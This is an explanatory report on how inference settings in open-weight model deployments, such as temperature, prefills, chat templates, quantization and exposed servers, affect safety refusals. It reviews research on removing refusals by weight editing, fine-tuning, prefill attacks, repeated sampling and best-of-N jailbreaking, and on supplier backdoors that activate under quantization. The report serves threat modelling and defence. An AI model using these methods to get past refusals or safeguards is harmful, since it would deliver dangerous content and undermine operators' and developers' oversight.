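# Security risks from inference settings in open-weight model deployments

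## What does the operator of an open-weight model control?

A large language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet.

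Downloaded weights have to be loaded into an inference engine, the software that turns requests into output. Common engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. Someone also has to decide how the engine formats a conversation, how it picks each word, how many bits it uses for each number, and who may connect to it, because the weights don't determine these. An inference setting is any choice outside the original weights that affects how the engine processes a request, whether made at launch or in the request itself.

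The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model on hardware it owns or rents. A user is anyone who sends requests to that model. A supplier is anyone who provides the files the operator loads, including the original developer and third parties who convert, compress or repackage models. One person is usually both operator and user on a laptop, but on a company server they are different people, and the operator may have good reason not to trust every user.

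Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware, and measure those refusals before release, but seldom under more than a few settings. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as judged by a specified person or model. An operator who changes a setting runs the same weights under conditions that the developer may never have tested.

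### From request to answer

Take a company that runs a model with vLLM on its own server, and an employee who types a question into a chat window.

**Network access.** The operator chooses the address and port where the server listens, and whether callers must present an API key, a secret string that marks them as permitted. A vLLM server requires a key only if the operator has set one, according to vLLM's list of launch options. Even then, the key protects only some of the server's paths and leaves others on the same port open, according to vLLM's *Security* page. Public exposure is common. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted 320,102 services reachable from the internet in April 2025.

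**Chat template and system prompt.** A conversation arrives as a list of messages, each with a role, but the model processes a single sequence. A chat template, a small program shipped with the model, converts the messages into the model's format and marks where each turn begins and ends. It also inserts the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, normally at the front. The operator can set the template, any variables passed to it, and whether the reply starts empty or with a prefill, which is opening text for the model to continue.

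A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The operator can set a maximum prompt length and choose which end to cut when a prompt exceeds it. An engine that keeps only the last tokens of a long prompt discards the beginning, which contains the system prompt.

The engine batches requests, processing several together, because graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they do many calculations at once. The same GPUs therefore process one employee's question at the same time as questions from strangers. The operator sets how much GPU memory the engine may use and how many GPUs share the work. A request can include a priority level if the operator has turned on priority scheduling.

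**Computation.** The engine runs the tokens through the weights and gets one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Much of the operator's control here concerns memory. Quantization stores weights or cached values in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The KV cache stores intermediate values, called keys and values, for the tokens already processed, so the engine doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The operator can quantize this cache too, down to 3 bits in vLLM. If the operator turns on prefix caching, the engine also reuses cached values between requests that begin with the same text. Replies then start sooner, and the delay before a reply can become a side channel, which is a leak through timing or another by-product of processing rather than through the output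 itself. The operator can also save time with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens that the large model accepts or rejects.

**Sampling.** The engine turns logits into probabilities and draws a token. The main control is the temperature T. A token with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 0. At T = 1 the leading token has an 88% chance; at T = 2 it falls to 73%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 98%. Engines treat a temperature of 0 as an instruction always to take the top token. Other settings trim the list before the draw: top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Constrained decoding goes further and forces the output to fit a grammar or schema by blocking every token that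 would break it. The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and computes again, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Both of those stopping rules are settings as well.

**Output parsing.** The model's raw output is a single stream of tokens. A reasoning parser separates the model's reasoning from its final answer, and a tool-call parser looks for requests to use a tool. According to Red Hat's documentation for its version of vLLM, operators should choose a tool-call parser that suits the model or plug in their own.

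**Tool calls.** A tool is an outside program, such as a search service or a code interpreter, that runs when the model's output contains a call to it. The result is added to the conversation, and the model runs again. vLLM connects only to tool servers that the operator names. One of its optional demonstration tools takes Python code written by the model and runs it in a container. vLLM's developers warn that this container has no network isolation by default, so code influenced by a hostile prompt may be able to reach internal machines.

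### Launch, request and downloaded files

The same setting can carry quite different risks depending on where its value comes from. In vLLM, when starting the server, the operator sets the network address, the API key, the numerical precision, the format of the KV cache, prefix caching, the parsers and the tool servers, and users normally cannot change them. The operator can make an exception by allowing adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the model) to load while the server runs, but vLLM's developers advise against this wherever untrusted clients can connect.

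Individual requests can also set many options. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation, a chat request can set the sampling rule, a minimum reply length, which tokens to allow or ban, a grammar or schema for the output, and variables for the chat template. It can also make the model ignore the end marker or continue a prefilled reply. Requests in the simpler completion format, which skips the chat template, can also cap the tokens spent on reasoning. A request can include a complete replacement chat template, but the launch option that makes the server trust one is off by default.

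This format does not separate the operator's choices from the user's. If the company's employee can reach the server only through a chat application that fills in the fields, the employee controls little beyond the text of the messages. If the employee can send requests directly to the engine, they can set all of those fields themselves. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, an intermediate server that passes on only approved traffic, and suggest that it also check the body of each request. They suggest this check to stop users from exhausting the machine's resources, but it could also remove a prefill.

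Other values come with the model. A download usually includes a tokenizer, a chat template and several configuration files along with the weights. vLLM applies the supplier's recommended sampling values by default. If the operator doesn't specify a quantization method or a maximum context length, vLLM looks for the method in the model's configuration and derives the length from it. So an operator who sets nothing has still accepted a full configuration, most of it from the supplier. These files change over time, and people patch them for practical reasons. For example, chriswritescode's *Update generation_config.json* proposed an edit to a model's sampling file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face because SGLang deployments were looping.

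One launch option controls whether the engine may run code that comes with the model. It is off by default in vLLM, but some models need it. A dishonest supplier could use any of the model's files, including the weights, to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen.

### Three kinds of deployment

How much of this anyone can change depends on who runs the engine.

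| | Closed hosted service | Third-party host of open weights | Self-hosted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | The provider decides | The host decides | The operator decides |
| Request settings | Those the provider accepts | Those the host passes on | Everything the engine supports, unless the operator blocks it |
| Model files | The provider's own | The host picks the version and precision | The operator picks the supplier |
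| Input and output filters | The provider runs them and customers cannot remove them | The host decides; customers can take the same model elsewhere | None unless the operator adds them, and the operator can remove them |

Closed services have been restricting what customers can set in a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request prefills the reply, forces a tool call or switches off the model's reasoning, and it tells customers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, written for an older model, describes a milder restriction, under which GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature or top-p value only when its reasoning effort is set to "none". But customers can impose a grammar on the text GPT-5.2 sends to tools, and most Fable 5.2 customers can still require output that fits a schema.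 OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that the supported settings differ between models, so even a closed service has no single configuration.

Closed providers also run checks that customers do not control. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous content, with Fable 5.2. Customers can have declined requests sent to another Claude model, but only one that Anthropic permits. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.

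A third-party host is the operator in the sense used here, and its customers are users. They can choose among hosts, but they generally have to trust what the host tells them about the precision, template and engine version it runs. An intermediary can also change how a request is handled. OpenRouter relays requests to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that closed model. Anthropic's own interface returns an error for some unsupported values for Fable 5.2. If a setting is ignored without an error, the customer may go on believing that it applies, and this could also happen with an intermediary in front of an open-weight model.

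An operator who downloads a model to run on their own server gets its trained refusals, which are in the weights, but not any classifier that the developer ran around its own hosted version. Operators can add a classifier themselves, and vLLM has a launch option for inserting extra processing code into the server. Self-hosting tools don't encourage this, though. Hou and colleagues catalogued 158 documented functions across 15 of these tools, and five concerned content moderation.

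### What developers set in practice

Public code gives some idea of how people use this freedom. In *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (October 2026), Zine, Martinez and colleagues examined projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that run models using Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM, or OpenAI's Python package, which can call OpenAI's models or any server that imitates its interface. In mid-September they collected Python projects with at least 50 stars (bookmarks from other users) and some activity since the start of 2025. They excluded copies, archived projects and anything named as a tutorial, demo or example.

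That gave 10,283 candidates. A program then parsed the source code without running it, looked for calls that load or query a model, and recorded each option the developer had named, along with its value when the code showed it. It found 5,398 projects that use at least one of the three systems, with 345,117 option occurrences. The researchers checked 180 detected configurations by hand. The program had identified the right system in 96.7% of them. Where a full check was possible, it had missed about 1% of the options and reported none that were absent from the code.

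Of the 331 options that the three systems document, 327 appear in at least one project, but 78.9% of options appear in at most a tenth of the projects that use the relevant system. People also set few options at a time, with a median of 2 for Transformers and 4 for both vLLM and OpenAI's package.

The sets are small, but they seldom match. Among combinations of two or more options, 61.6% of those for Transformers occurred in only one project, as did 56.8% for vLLM and 59.6% for OpenAI's package. The true variety is larger, because Zine and colleagues compared only the names of the options, so two projects that differ only in their temperature values count as identical. These percentages are shares of distinct combinations, not of projects, and a few popular combinations cover many projects. The most common one for vLLM, a length limit plus a temperature, appeared in 196 of the 991 projects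 that set several options together. Temperature values also varied. For vLLM, 32.9% of the observed values were 0, 15.0% were 1, and 9.8% were 0.7.

The study's gaps matter more for security than for performance research, which it was meant to guide. It covers only public Python code, so it leaves out private and industrial deployments. It counts only options that developers set explicitly, so it misses settings left at their defaults. It can also miss shell scripts, container files and environment variables, where many operators put their vLLM launch settings, so it probably covers request settings better than launch settings. The program could not work out the value for 22.9% of the occurrences.

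The chat template was the only documented vLLM option that no project in the study set. Almost everyone may accept the supplier's template, or those who replace it may do so in files the study did not cover. The researchers excluded the option that lets a model's own code run, reasoning that it does not affect generation. That is reasonable in a study of generation, but this option may be the most important line in the file for an operator worried about a dishonest supplier.

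A safety test at one configuration covers only that configuration, and many deployments use others. Testing them all is infeasible. Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026), in *Pimp My LLM*, modelled just the text-generation settings of the Transformers library, reduced the numerical ones to a few representative values, and still arrived at about 9.37 × 10^12 valid configurations. Testing one per second would take nearly 300,000 years. They instead used a software-testing technique that selects a small sample in which every valid pair of choices occurs together at least once. They measured energy use, speed and accuracy, but a safety tester could use the same technique to measure refusals.

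This variety may be less of a problem than it seems, because many of the options that make one project's combination unique, such as the number of GPUs, may have little or no effect on what a model refuses. The GitHub study did not test this. Since most options stay at their defaults, a tester who covers the defaults and then varies temperature, top-p, reply length and precision would cover much of ordinary use.

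Ordinary use doesn't predict what an attacker will do, though. An attacker who can send any field the engine accepts will look for the value that works best, even if hardly anyone else has ever set it.

### Settings without a threat model

A threat model states what is to be protected, from whom, what those adversaries can do, and which defences the operator relies on. vLLM's developers provide one for prefix caching. The operator needs to protect the text of each user's prompts from other users of the same server, who can send guesses and time the replies. The defence is a secret value, the cache salt, which the application attaches to each request so that only requests with the same secret share cached text. The developers also explain that the defence fails if others can guess the salt, and that deployments with a single tenant don't need it.

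The cache salt is listed with the other request fields, including the minimum reply length and the list of allowed tokens. For those two, vLLM's documentation gives only a data type and a default value. Its security page covers networks, keys, caches, media files, tools and exhausted memory in some depth, but does not cover whether a sampling rule, a prefill or a restricted token list could change what the model refuses.

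A setting has never been threat-modelled if nobody has written down who can change it, which value would be worst, what that value would put at risk, or which defence would catch it. The setting may be harmless, but the operator cannot tell whether its default reflects a decision about safety or a programmer's convenience. The operator also has no reason to look at the setting again when circumstances change, such as when a server built for five colleagues opens to the public.

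Analysis done for one deployment does not carry over to another. Anthropic rejects prefilled replies on Fable 5.2, but vLLM accepts them from anyone who can send the server a request, so an operator who serves an open-weight model through vLLM has to decide again whether to allow them.

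## If an operator can retrain the model, why do inference settings matter?

Even if an operator strips prefills from every request, anyone with a copy of the weights can still remove the model's refusals. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, or they can edit the weights directly without training. A malicious operator who can do either has no need to experiment with temperatures and chat templates, so it's fair to ask whether inference settings add to the danger.

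### How easily refusals come out

Good evidence supports this objection. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, September 2026) studies an edited version of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters. The edit relies on an earlier finding that, in many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. If the weights are edited so that they add nothing along that direction, the model mostly stops refusing. Researchers had previously shown this only on models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

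The original model refused 51% to 100% of the prompts in seven harmful test sets. The edited model refused 8% to 48%, a fall of 41 to 89 percentage points depending on the set. Removing a random direction instead did not change the refusal rates, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the fall. Four capability tests showed no detectable change, but they were too small to rule out a drop of 3.7 points on one of them, a test of general knowledge.

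After the edit, the model still refused 62% of requests about violence in one test set, but it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime in another. The cybercrime result is probably more worrying for server operators.

Shi and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs), a few hundred prompts and about five minutes of writing to disk. Most attackers don't need to do this, because the edited model is public. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

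### Four attacker positions

The objection assumes that the person who wants harmful output also holds the weights and runs them. That is only one of four positions:

- A malicious operator runs the model and wants it to misbehave.
- A malicious user sends requests to a model that an honest operator runs.
- A malicious supplier provides files that an honest operator loads.
- An honest operator weakens the model's safety by accident. Nobody is attacking at first, though somebody may later find the weakness.

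The objection largely succeeds in the first position and fails in the other three.

### The malicious operator

A malicious operator can fine-tune the model, edit its weights or change an inference setting. All three work, but the published figures come from different models, prompts and judges, so any comparison is rough.

Fine-tuning is the most dependable way to get past a model's refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning, against 21 open-weight models and searched for the best version of each attack. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied with a harmful request. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping at least 90% of its original score on a general capability test. The attacker doesn't have to retrain much of the model. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,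 2026) tuned less than 1% of the parameters in each of five models. On average, 78.6% of harmful prompts then got a harmful answer, but only 50.5% got one that was also coherent, on topic and specific.

Editing a model's weights to remove refusals, commonly called "abliteration", is cheaper than retraining, but the results vary more. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested several editing methods on older and newer releases from four model families. Google's Gemma 4 31B still refused 90.1% of harmful prompts after one method, no fewer than the unedited model, but only 0.6% after another. Edited models published by other people sometimes refused fewer prompts than Young's own. A public edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. A malicious operator who lacks the skill to edit a model well can therefore download one that someone else has edited.

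The best-studied change of setting is the prefill. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that an attacker who can try many prefills succeeds about as often as one using an edited model. They also used GPT-5.2 to compare the harmful answers from the two methods for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs for two versions of Qwen3-Next.

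| | Fine-tuning | Weight editing | Changing a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Collecting examples, then running and adjusting a training job | Running an automated tool and choosing among its results | Filling in a request field or writing a little code |
| Compute, beyond running the model | One GPU and under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model, in earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite | One GPU for models of 22 to 32 billion parameters (Young) | Almost none for a single attempt |
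| Capability loss | Up to the attacker: Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on a general test when Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness alone | Within 1 point for the most thorough public edits, but 21 points for one of Young's | 10 to 54 points on a maths test for gpt-oss-120b when the prefill skipped its reasoning, and little for most prefills on Qwen3-Next (Struppek and colleagues) |

The capability figures depend heavily on the test. According to *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), maths problems are especially sensitive to weight edits, because a small disturbance early in a chain of steps can make the final answer wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash showed no loss on such a test. Under prefilling, gpt-oss-120b lost much of its maths ability but still gave the preferred harmful answers, perhaps because many harmful requests need facts more than reasoning.

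The objection that inference settings don't matter is right, or nearly right, when the operator is malicious. Changing a setting is the easiest of the three, and on some models it gives better answers, but a malicious operator can download an uncensored model for free, so locking down the settings would hardly inconvenience them.

### Can developers make refusals permanent?

The objection would weaken if developers could train safeguards that survive tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers should try. Because anyone who holds a model can trivially disable a filter placed around it, they want to build protection into the weights by selecting training data carefully and training the model to resist later modification. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim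 is to make removing it laborious.

Current methods fall well short of that. Developers often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure. Even if a defence withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

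One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and penalises the model for how harmful it becomes afterwards. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended original. However, it scored only about 18% on the general capability test, compared with about 45% for the original, so few people would choose to run it.

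Another defence, SEAM, is designed so that hostile fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed both defences without fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, weight editing raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. These figures overstate how well any single edit works, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. A single generic prefill had little effect on this model, but on a 3-billion-parameter model with SEAM, the prefill alone reached 20%, the edit alone 41%, and the two together 80%.

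Inference settings would matter more to a malicious operator if tamper resistance improved. An operator who couldn't retrain the model would try prefilling its response next, and a developer who had tested only against fine-tuning would have missed that attack. Kuo and colleagues propose training against weight edits as well, which lowered the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%.

Another approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues consider this promising for whole fields of technical knowledge and less so for tendencies such as refusal. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much protection it gives. They fine-tuned two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project on questions about hazardous biology.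 One had been trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. After 293 training steps, the filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9%. They then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged but makes it learn faster. The rescaled model reached 69.3%, so filtering no longer gave an advantage.

That result is serious but limited, because it rests on three runs per model and one length of attack. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model still scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered one. This gap is within the variation between runs, but filtering may still slow an attacker down a little.

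An operator can also exploit a weakness in filtering without retraining the model. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had no knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them well when given a document containing the answer. An operator who connects such a model to a search tool may therefore restore its access to the information the developer filtered out.

### The malicious user

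An operator's ability to retrain the model doesn't help an attacker who is only a user of the server. That user controls only what the server accepts in a request. If it accepts a prefill or a replacement system prompt, the user can attack through those fields. The exception is a server that lets users load adapters, which is close to letting them retrain the model.

A malicious user may have reasons to use an operator's server even though uncensored models are free to download. A 320-billion-parameter model takes about 320 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold, and the operator has already paid for a machine that can run it. The server may also provide access to things that no download contains, such as other people's conversations or a tool connected to the company's internal systems. A user who has the hardware and only wants harmful text would probably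 download an uncensored model instead.

Defences around the model are most useful when the operator is honest and the attacker is a user, because the user can't switch them off. Shi and colleagues conclude from their edit that an operator can't rely on the weights alone to maintain refusals, and that properties like this need to be enforced in the inference software and in the systems that connect a model to its tools. This doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, who worry about an operator who removes the filter, while Shi and colleagues have in mind one who wants to keep it. A developer publishing weights has to plan for both, but a company running its own server can assume that its operator is honest and put most of its effort into defending against what users can send.

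### The malicious supplier

Inference settings still matter when a malicious supplier can retrain the model, because an honest operator runs it. If the operator tries a few harmful prompts before launch, they will notice a model that never refuses. The supplier does better with a change that stays hidden until deployment, such as a backdoor that becomes active only when the operator quantizes the weights. The supplier could also leave the weights alone and tamper with the chat template.

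The ability to retrain makes settings matter more when someone else may have retrained the model before the operator received it, since the operator's choice of setting may decide whether planted behaviour ever appears. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many people, sometimes in several countries, before anyone deploys them. Any of those people could introduce harmful behaviour, and it may be hard to work out afterwards who did.

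### The honest operator

An operator who wants the model's refusals to work can lose some of them while trying to do something else. The ease of retraining the model to remove refusals doesn't affect this risk, because this operator has no use for an uncensored model.

Developers can already make a model less safe by accident when they fine-tune it. Hossain and colleagues tested malicious training data, and also harmless data to imitate a developer adapting a model to an ordinary task. The harmless data still made the models more harmful, with little loss of capability, though the effect was much less severe. For an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks.

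Changing inference settings can do the same kind of damage as retraining, with less effort. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists quantization, along with hostile fine-tuning and planted backdoors, among the changes that can defeat safeguards in the weights. Many operators quantize a model just because it won't otherwise fit in memory. Young used identical sampling settings for every model in his comparison because refusal is so sensitive to them, and operators routinely adjust those settings to make replies less repetitive.

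A malicious operator knows that the refusals are gone, but an honest one may not, and may still rely on the developer's published test results when deciding to connect the model to customers and tools.

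## Can changing the sampling settings undo a model's refusals?

Changing the sampling settings can undo some refusals. A model trained to refuse a harmful request still assigns a small probability to words that would begin an answer, and the sampling rule determines how often the engine picks one. On recent models, most refusals persist even at a very high temperature. But testing only one reply per request underestimates the chance that a user who repeats the request many times will get an answer.

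### How a refusal can lose the draw

Suppose a model has just read a harmful request, and only two tokens could come next. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 5. The other begins an answer and has a logit of 1. The temperature formula then gives

p(comply) = exp(1/T) / (exp(5/T) + exp(1/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4/T)).

This probability is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 11.9% at a temperature of 2. It is zero under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

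Top-p and top-k then limit which tokens can be sampled. With a top-p of 0.9, only the refusal token remains at a temperature of 1, because its probability alone is at least 90%. At a temperature of 2, its probability is only 88.1%, so the compliant token remains too. A top-k of 2 keeps both tokens, no matter how unlikely the second one is.

| Temperature | Chance of complying, no trimming | With top-p of 0.9 | With top-k of 2 |
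|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

These figures assume that the engine applies the temperature before top-k and top-p. vLLM does this, according to its sampler documentation, but llama.cpp's server applies the temperature last by default, according to the guide *Sampling args in llama-server*. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, vLLM would therefore pick the compliant token 11.9% of the time. llama.cpp would never pick it, because top-p would remove it before the temperature could raise its probability.

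The effect reverses at temperatures below 1. With logits of 5 and 3 and a temperature of 0.5, vLLM would remove the compliant token, while llama.cpp would leave it a 1.8% chance. An operator who copies the same settings from one engine to the other may therefore get a different refusal rate. The order of temperature and filtering doesn't matter if top-k is the only filter, because temperature never changes which tokens rank highest.

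Greedy decoding doesn't fully protect a model's refusals, because vLLM applies token bans, score adjustments and repetition penalties before it picks the highest-scoring token. A user who can set those fields can still change the reply.

The two-token example probably exaggerates how much depends on the first token sampled. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and an unlikely first word may just begin a refusal in different words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a temperature of 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to prompts it would normally refuse departed from the usual wording within four tokens, but about half of those still used recognisable refusal language. The paper also reports that a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it has produced any tokens, predict almost perfectly whether it will refuse.

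### What happens to a single reply

Huang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) that changing settings such as the temperature, without changing the weights, was enough to make open models of that time give many more harmful answers. They suggested that developers had fitted safety training too closely to each model's default settings.

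Later results show smaller effects. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of prompts got different labels on different seeds at a temperature of 0, rising to 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

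Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1, where it occurred in 3.0% of replies. Raising the temperature made the models less consistent but not more compliant overall. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies may have been too incoherent to count as answers, but did not test this.

Incoherence limits what an attacker can gain by raising the temperature. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of its replies were degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5, and nearly all were at 2. Newer rules for trimming unlikely tokens adapt to the model's uncertainty and keep replies readable at these temperatures. This is useful for fiction and brainstorming, but it also gives attackers readable answers instead of gibberish.

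Few studies seem to have repeated these experiments on models released in 2026. Howard and colleagues provide the broadest test, covering two recent Qwen models, three Gemma 4 models and two older models. They ran 2,650 prompts under greedy decoding to find the ones each model refused, then drew ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, counting one reply per prompt. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three prompt sets.

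These were plain requests without any jailbreak wording, and there is little evidence on how temperature interacts with jailbreaks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a small test in which models took on different personas while under attack. As the temperature rose from 0, the attack success rates for the different personas converged under one attack and diverged under another. All the rates were between 0% and 18%, too low to say much about temperature in general.

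### What happens when the user tries again

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has a 1% chance of producing a compliant response, 100 tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Raising the temperature makes repeated tries more effective. In the two-token example without trimming, ten tries would produce at least one compliant token 17% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 72% at a temperature of 2.

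Howard and colleagues tested whether changing the sampling settings can undo a model's refusals. The table shows the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
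| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Even at a temperature of 1, an ordinary setting, ten tries got past 3% to 17% of refusals. A reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful, so these are not attack success rates. Every model had also refused some harmless prompts, which the table includes. The models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to a model like the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash.

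Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two tries, counting only prompts that had produced full compliance at least once. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%) produced full compliance in any of 20 replies. Requests for copyrighted text, which are not what most people worry about, were also far less stable than other kinds.

### Why the simple formula overestimates success

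Repeated attempts are not always independent. If a request fixes the random seed or sets the temperature to 0, the engine should return much the same reply each time.

Variation between prompts matters more, because for a given average chance of success per try, it always lowers the success rate over repeated tries. Suppose an attacker has a large set of prompts with an average chance of 1% per try. If every prompt has exactly that chance, 100 tries each will succeed at least once on 63% of the prompts. If half have a 2% chance and the rest have none, that falls to 43%. If one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do, it stays at 1% however many tries the attacker makes.

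Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models this for best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes N slightly altered versions of a prompt and draws M replies to each. The chance that a reply to version a of prompt b is harmful is

p = exp(−α_b − η_ab / T),

capped at 1. Here α_b is a fixed barrier that belongs to the prompt, and η_ab is a second barrier that changes at random with each altered version. The attack's overall success rate is the average, over all prompts, of

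1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N.

A version of a prompt that has failed many times will probably fail again, because the same barrier applies to every reply to it. At first, sampling another reply helps about as much as trying another version, but further replies to the same version help less and less.

Temperature also has a limited effect because T divides only the second barrier in the formula. Biroli found an average fixed barrier of 2.14 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. If a prompt with that fixed barrier has a 1% chance of success at a temperature of 1, the chance rises to 3.4% at a temperature of 2 and cannot exceed 11.8% at any temperature. If T divided both barriers, the chance at a temperature of 2 would be 10%.

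Biroli fitted the statistical model to data from five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two of them, he used data from up to 100 versions of each prompt to predict how many prompts they would still refuse after 10,000 versions. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for an earlier method.

Earlier researchers had found that the share of prompts a model still refuses falls as a power law in the number of tries, which appears as a straight line on a log-log plot. Biroli found that the line bends downwards, so a developer who extrapolates a straight line from a hundred tries will overestimate how many prompts the model still refuses after ten thousand. Most of his experiments altered prompts by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user can't do, but a check with character-level changes gave the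 same pattern.

The absolute numbers are much less certain because they depend on the judge. One judge model flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Repeated sampling increases the effect of such errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies at random, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 100 tries per prompt.

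### Searching for harmful replies

Sampling replies at random mostly finds the likely ones, so it can miss harmful replies that are rare. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether, for a given model, prompt and sampling rule, any harmful reply has at least a specified probability.

If each step allows ten tokens, there are 10^20 possible replies of just 20 tokens, which is too many to check. The BOA system first draws ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible replies, using a judge model to score unfinished ones and extending the most promising first. When it looks ahead, it gives each allowed token an equal chance for the first 20 positions, where refusals usually begin, and then follows the model's own probabilities. BOA runs for up to ten minutes per prompt.

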